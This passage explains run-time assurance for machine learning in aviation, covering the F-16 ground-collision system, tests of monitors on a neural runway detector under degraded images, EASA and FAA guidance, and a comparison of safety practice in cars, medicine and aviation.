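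The timing has to be precise. An F-16 diving at 30 degrees and 250 metres per second loses 125 metres of height in the second it takes to roll upright, and roughly another 210 metres in a 5 g pull-up. The system therefore has to act by about 335 metres above flat ground, plus a margin. But fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, so a system that acted several seconds early would interfere with normal flying, and pilots would want to switch it off. The designers therefore ranked doing no harm and not getting in the pilot's way above preventing collisions.

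By 2019 the system had saved at least seven pilots. In 2016, for example, a student pilot passed out over Arizona, and the system pulled the diving aircraft up. This record is strong evidence for run-time assurance, though the task suits it unusually well. The ground doesn't move, engineers can map it in advance, and pulling up is nearly always the right response.

### Monitors for a camera-guided landing

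A network that finds the runway in a camera image is much harder to check. Dario and colleagues point out that traditional monitors need a second source of information, and that complex vision tasks have no straightforward alternative to a neural network. They therefore tested how well the three monitors described earlier catch a runway detector's mistakes.

The detector was designed to work in clear daylight, between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway, and within set limits on the aircraft's path and angle. Only 64% of the 12,212 synthetic training images met the limits on position and angle, so the researchers removed the rest. The final test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that were not in the training data. A detection counted as correct only if its box closely matched the runway's outline.

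The monitors ran in sequence. The first compared the aircraft's position and angle with the design limits, the second checked image properties such as brightness, and the third checked the network's internal signals. The researchers then degraded the images to imitate bad weather and camera faults. This didn't affect the position data, so they tested only the other two monitors on these images. The table shows the combined results of those two per 1,000 images:

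| Images | Detector errors | Errors caught | Correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original test images | 202 | 71 | 202 |
| Severe fog | 293 | 284 | 672 |
| Medium frosted-glass blur | 386 | 112 | 214 |
| Severe brightening | 605 | 605 | 395 |

In severe fog, the monitors caught nearly every error but also rejected 95% of the detector's correct outputs. In severe brightening, they rejected every image, and a simple light sensor could have done the same. Blur was the most worrying case, because the detector made nearly twice as many errors as usual and the monitors missed 71% of them. A developer who tested only fog and brightening would have been far too confident in the monitors.

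Rejecting a single image doesn't have to end a landing, because the aircraft can estimate its position from its own motion until the next image. But fog can last for the whole approach, and the pilot or autopilot would then have to climb away and try again or land another way. Another weakness is that the position check might depend on satellite navigation, when camera-guided landing is useful partly because satellite signals can fail.

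These results come from synthetic images, judged one at a time, so they say little about how often a real approach would fail.

### Guidance on machine learning in aircraft

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its main technical guidance, a concept paper, in 2024. The paper covers machine learning that assists people or works in a team with them, and assumes the model stays fixed after approval. Dario and colleagues note that EASA stresses the need to detect inputs unlike the training data. In November 2025, the agency began consulting on its first regulatory proposal for AI in aviation, which turns much of this work into more formal specifications.

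The US Federal Aviation Administration published a roadmap for AI safety in 2024. It distinguishes models that finish learning before use from those that keep learning in flight. It favours starting with low-risk uses and building experience. The roadmap is a plan of work and sets no requirements for manufacturers.

Existing certification rules apply to aircraft that contain machine learning, but they were written for software whose engineers can trace every line of code to a requirement. Nobody can do this for the weights of a neural network. Run-time assurance is attractive partly because engineers can trace the monitor and the backup to requirements.

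### How the two fields compare with cars

| | Cars | Medicine | Aviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| How soon failures become known | Often within seconds or days | Hours to years, and treatment can hide them | Soon after a flight, but serious failures are very rare |
| Safe state | Usually a stop away from traffic | Clinicians work without the tool | None in the air, so a backup has to keep flying |
| Who reports failures | Mostly the manufacturer or operator | Manufacturers and hospitals, with voluntary reports from clinicians | Manufacturers, airlines and crews |
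| Changes after approval | US companies can update without prior federal approval | Changes in an approved plan need no new submission | The model stays fixed, and a new version needs assessment |

Switching off a medical tool can be difficult when a hospital depends on it. Wong and colleagues could not test both versions of the sepsis model with its alerts hidden from staff, because the hospitals relied on the alerts for patient care. A hospital should therefore practise working without a tool, much as a robotaxi developer should test what its cars do when they lose their connection.

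Aviation's confidential reporting could also work for autonomous vehicles. In the United States, pilots can report their own mistakes and near misses to a programme that NASA runs, and they get some protection from penalties in return. A similar programme for safety drivers and remote assistants could reveal problems that don't lead to crashes, including ones their employers may not want to publicise.

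Change plans from medicine would be harder to apply to autonomous vehicles. A plan for Waymo's prediction software could have required tests with stopped school buses before the August 2025 update, but only if someone had anticipated a problem with buses. Such plans would work best for routine changes, such as retraining a detector for a new camera, where engineers know in advance what could go wrong.
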